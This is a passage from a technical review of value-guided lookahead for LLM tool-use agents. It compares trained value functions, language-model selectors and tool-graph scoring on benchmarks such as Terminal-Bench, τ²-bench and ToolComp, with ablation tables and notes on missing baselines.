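3. A language model that imagines several later calls after each alternative and judges whether the task would be completed. It repeats this several times, and the researchers discard pairs on which its judgments conflict.

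Besides the usual loss on each value, training uses a loss on the difference between the two:

gap loss = [ (v₁ − v₂) − (y₁ − y₂) ]²

where v₁ and v₂ are the estimates and y₁ and y₂ the labels. AgentPRM's change loss works in the same way on successive steps of one run. The gap loss compares two alternative calls instead, so it trains directly for the choice that a search has to make.

The model also outputs a confidence, and the agent executes the candidate with the highest product of value and confidence. This favours familiar calls, which may be useful when the value function has seen few examples. But it would choose the wrong call on order 4417 if reading the refund policy had a value of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.55, and issuing a refund had a value of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.95. Reading the policy would score 0.44, and the refund would score 0.48.

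The researchers tested the method on three tool-use benchmarks with two small policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. It had the highest success rate in all six settings, beating the best earlier method by 2.7 to 21.5 points, with an average margin of 9.9. The table shows how the average success rate changed when they removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
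| Full method | 49.7 |
| No confidence score | 45.7 |
| No value-based reward in training | 44.4 |
| No pairs judged by a language model | 43.9 |
| No value guidance when generating runs | 43.7 |
| No gap loss | 41.9 |
| No simulated pairs | 38.6 |

Value guidance added about six points, but this difference does not isolate the effect of search. The value function also guided the runs on which the policy trained, so removing the guidance produced a different policy. The comparison with earlier methods does not control for the number of tokens used, and GPT-4o judged whether each run had succeeded by reading the record of calls and responses. The results do support training on comparisons, because removing the gap loss hurt the value function more than removing any other part of its training objective that the researchers tested.

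The same experiments include *ToolChain*, the search over API calls based on A*. It beat ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions, in four of the six settings. In one of the other two, a benchmark with more than 15,000 tools, its success rate was 16.9%, about half of ReAct's 32.7%, which shows that more search does not make up for a poor scoring rule.

### A language model as the selector

Bhandari and colleagues replaced the trained value function with a general language model that chooses among the candidates. They call this turn-level best-of-N, and it is one-step lookahead with a prompted selector.

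The test used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, with four attempts per task. The selector was Kimi-K3 in some runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in others. The table shows success averaged over the two selectors, and the range across them for steps and tokens. Token counts include only generated tokens.

| Agent | Candidates per step | Tasks solved (%) | Average steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
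| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5 | 64.9 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8 | 40.4–40.5 | 5.2–5.7× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2 | 34.0–34.3 | 8.2–8.7× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 1× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9 | 41.0–41.2 | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7 | 33.9–36.8 | 5.6–6.3× |

Two candidates gave about the same results as one. Four or eight candidates helped both agents, although the larger agent did no better with eight than with four.

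The runs became shorter because the selectors tended to choose actions that changed something or tested a change over actions that only inspected files. They also tended to choose actions that chained several commands, so each step did more. On 36 of the harder tasks, another model checked the recorded runs for bad habits. The share of runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed command fell by 14 to 18 percentage points.

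Lookahead corrected different faults in the two agents. Selecting among eight candidates, compared with no selection, cut the share of attempts in which the larger agent exceeded its context window from 4.2% to 0.1%, but its rate of wrong submissions hardly changed, going from 20.2% to 20.9%. The smaller agent's rate of wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. A selector can evidently help an agent that wanders, and it can help a weak agent choose a better approach.

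Two baselines are missing. The first is the larger agent making three complete attempts. Its guided run used 3.6 times the tokens, enough for those attempts with some left over for choosing among them. The second is the selector working alone, since both selectors are stronger than the agents they guided. Public tests with a different harness put Kimi-K3 at about 88% on the same tasks, ten points above the best guided result. When choosing among four candidates, Kimi-K3 wrote almost as many tokens as the larger agent working alone, not counting the history it read at each step. Letting Kimi-K3 do the tasks itself would probably have been simpler and more successful.

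In *Mid-Harness* (2026), Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues independently studied the same idea, holding the model and harness fixed and varying how the agent checks its candidate actions. They focus on using the agent's own model as the checker, which removes the need for a stronger one. According to Bhandari and colleagues, the agents mostly had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the strong selector used for comparison. Kang and colleagues also trained a small model on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons and used it as the selector, which improved accuracy and would cut most of the selector's cost. Bhandari and colleagues doubt that such a model would do as well on unfamiliar tasks, and suggest calling the strong selector at only a few steps instead.

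### Values from a graph of tools

*ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* tests whether a developer can get a useful value with no rewards and no recorded runs. The system first builds a graph in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the first can supply information the second needs. Looking up an order, for example, supplies the payment details that a refund requires. A simple value then follows from the graph:

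q(e, a) = γ · [ p · V(e ∪ O) + (1 − p) · V(e) ]

Here e is the set of kinds of information the agent has, O is what call a would add to e, p is the chance that the call works, and γ is the discount factor. V(e) is 1 once the agent can call the tool that would fulfil the request, −1 if no call is possible, and otherwise the highest q among the calls the agent can make. The full method also lowers values that depend on uncertain arrows.

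This value depends only on which tool the agent calls. A full refund and a refund minus the fee use the same tool, so they get the same value even though only one is right. A second version, the LLM estimator, gives a language model the graph's evidence, this value, the whole history and each candidate's arguments. The model scores each candidate from 0 to 10.

The table gives success rates, in percent, with four candidates per step. ToolComp is a set of questions that require several tools, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The system puts the scores into words and the agent makes the final choice, so the method is closer to advising the agent than to a strict search.

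| Method | ToolComp: Ministral 8B | Gemma 31B | DeepSeek 685B | τ²-bench: Ministral 8B | Gemma 31B | DeepSeek 685B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 56.9 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 40.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
| Tools ranked by relevance in the graph | 54.8 | 74.1 | 69.5 | 37.0 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 62.7 |
| Value from the graph alone | 55.8 | 71.6 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 59.9 |
| Language-model scorer | 62.0 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 71.0 |

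The graph value alone made the average agent worse, and a neural network trained to imitate it did worse still, at 58.0%. The language-model scorer helped in every setting. Gemma 31B was always the scorer, so in the Gemma columns it scored its own candidates, with gains of 7.1 and 6.0 points. The much larger DeepSeek model gained 4.9 and 8.0 points. A scorer can therefore help without being stronger than the agent, which the experiments of Bhandari and colleagues could not show.

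The researchers did not test the same scorer without the graph, so the graph's contribution is unknown. Each figure comes from one run of the benchmark, with 100 tasks for τ²-bench and 214 for ToolComp. In a separate test of width on τ²-bench, average success was 61.1% with one candidate, 66.4% with four and 64.7% with eight, while tokens per task rose from 68,000 to 155,000 and then 272,000. Building the graph used another 88,000 tokens per task when spread over the 100 test tasks, a share that would shrink if a deployment handled more tasks. Nobody compared the method with two or three complete attempts using the same number of tokens.

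### Whether the scorer needs training

A trained value function is evidently not essential, since general language models chose actions well enough to help on Terminal-Bench, ToolComp and τ²-bench. But prompting does not make every model a good scorer. *AgentRM* trains a reward model on values taken from search trees and uses it to guide a policy whose weights stay fixed. *ToolGraph* reports that, in those experiments, an untrained judge of the same size scored slightly below greedy decoding, so a scorer of that size helped only when it was trained.

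The two kinds of scorer also differ in how much compute they use. On Terminal-Bench, the selectors generated between 67,000 and 125,000 tokens per attempt, while a trained value function outputs one number per candidate. Training is worthwhile when an agent will handle many similar tasks whose outcomes the developer can check. For a new set of tools with no recorded runs, a prompted model is the practical way to start.

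The results of Seer and *ToolPRMBench* suggest that a trained scorer carries over to new policies more easily than to new tools.

### Stronger and better-trained policies

Lookahead may correct fewer mistakes if reinforcement learning has already taught the policy to choose well without it. The evidence is indirect, because no experiment varies only the policy's training while keeping the value-guided search fixed.

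*KARL* comes closest, though it merges runs instead of using guided search. On the medical reports, reinforcement learning raised the score of a single run from 66.0 to 80.2. With 20 merged runs, the trained policy scored 86.7, only 5.9 points above the untrained one. Merging thus added about 15 points to the untrained policy and 6.5 to the trained one. On BrowseComp-Plus, it added at least 19 points before training and 11.0 after. The trained policy stayed ahead at every number of runs, so the researchers call training and test-time computation complementary. However, on the two tasks used in training, the extra runs raised scores much less after training than before.

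After three rounds of training on the medical reports, one attempt by the policy was as good as the best of eight attempts by the original model, so training provided some of the gain that had previously required repeated sampling. But the policy trained on BrowseComp-Plus still gained 10.8 points from value-guided search.

The gain from parallel runs may also depend on how the policy was trained. Another policy, trained to imitate runs by two expert agents, improved from 69.1 to 75.3 with parallel runs on the tasks the experts had learned, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on other tasks. The policy trained by reinforcement learning improved on both sets of tasks.

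Whether more capable models benefit less depends on how the gain is measured. On Terminal-Bench, the best setting added 7.7 points to the weaker agent and 4.6 to the stronger one, but those gains are 15% and 17% of the tasks each agent had been failing. In the *ToolGraph* experiments, the gain from the scorer does not decline steadily from the smallest agent to the largest, but Seer's small agents gained far more than its large ones. A stronger policy leaves fewer failures to fix, which by itself tends to shrink the gain in points. The compute used per step does not shrink with it, so each additional solved task takes more compute.

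### When lookahead helped and when it failed

The table groups the results by condition. Its last column names what would most change the reading of each result.

| Condition | Result | Evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tool, trained value model, short answers that allow a vote | 59.6 to 70.4 | *KARL* | About level with merging 20 ordinary runs |
| Only one call per step can run, value function trained on the agent's own runs | One guided run about equal to the best of five | Zainullina and colleagues | 50 problems |
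| Small agents with predicted tool responses | Large gains, smaller for large agents | Seer | Many more model calls |
| Value function trained on pairs of calls | 43.7 to 49.7 | Li and colleagues | It also shaped the policy's training |
| Strong language model chooses among four or eight actions | 3 to 8 points more, with runs 40–50% shorter | Bhandari and colleagues | The selector might do better alone |
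| Scorer reads the history and the arguments | 63.6 to 71.0 | *ToolGraph* | No test of the scorer without the graph |
| Scorer considers only which tool is called | 63.6 down to 59.9 | *ToolGraph* | One run per setting |
| Untrained judge the size of a small reward model | Slightly below greedy | *AgentRM* | Depends on the judge |
| Scorer trained on complete runs, used on partial ones in a wide beam | Worse than no search for a small agent | Xi and colleagues | Larger agent not harmed in the same way |
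| All candidates give up after an error | 39.2 down to 27.5 | Li and Tao | 51 questions, and a higher temperature than the greedy run |
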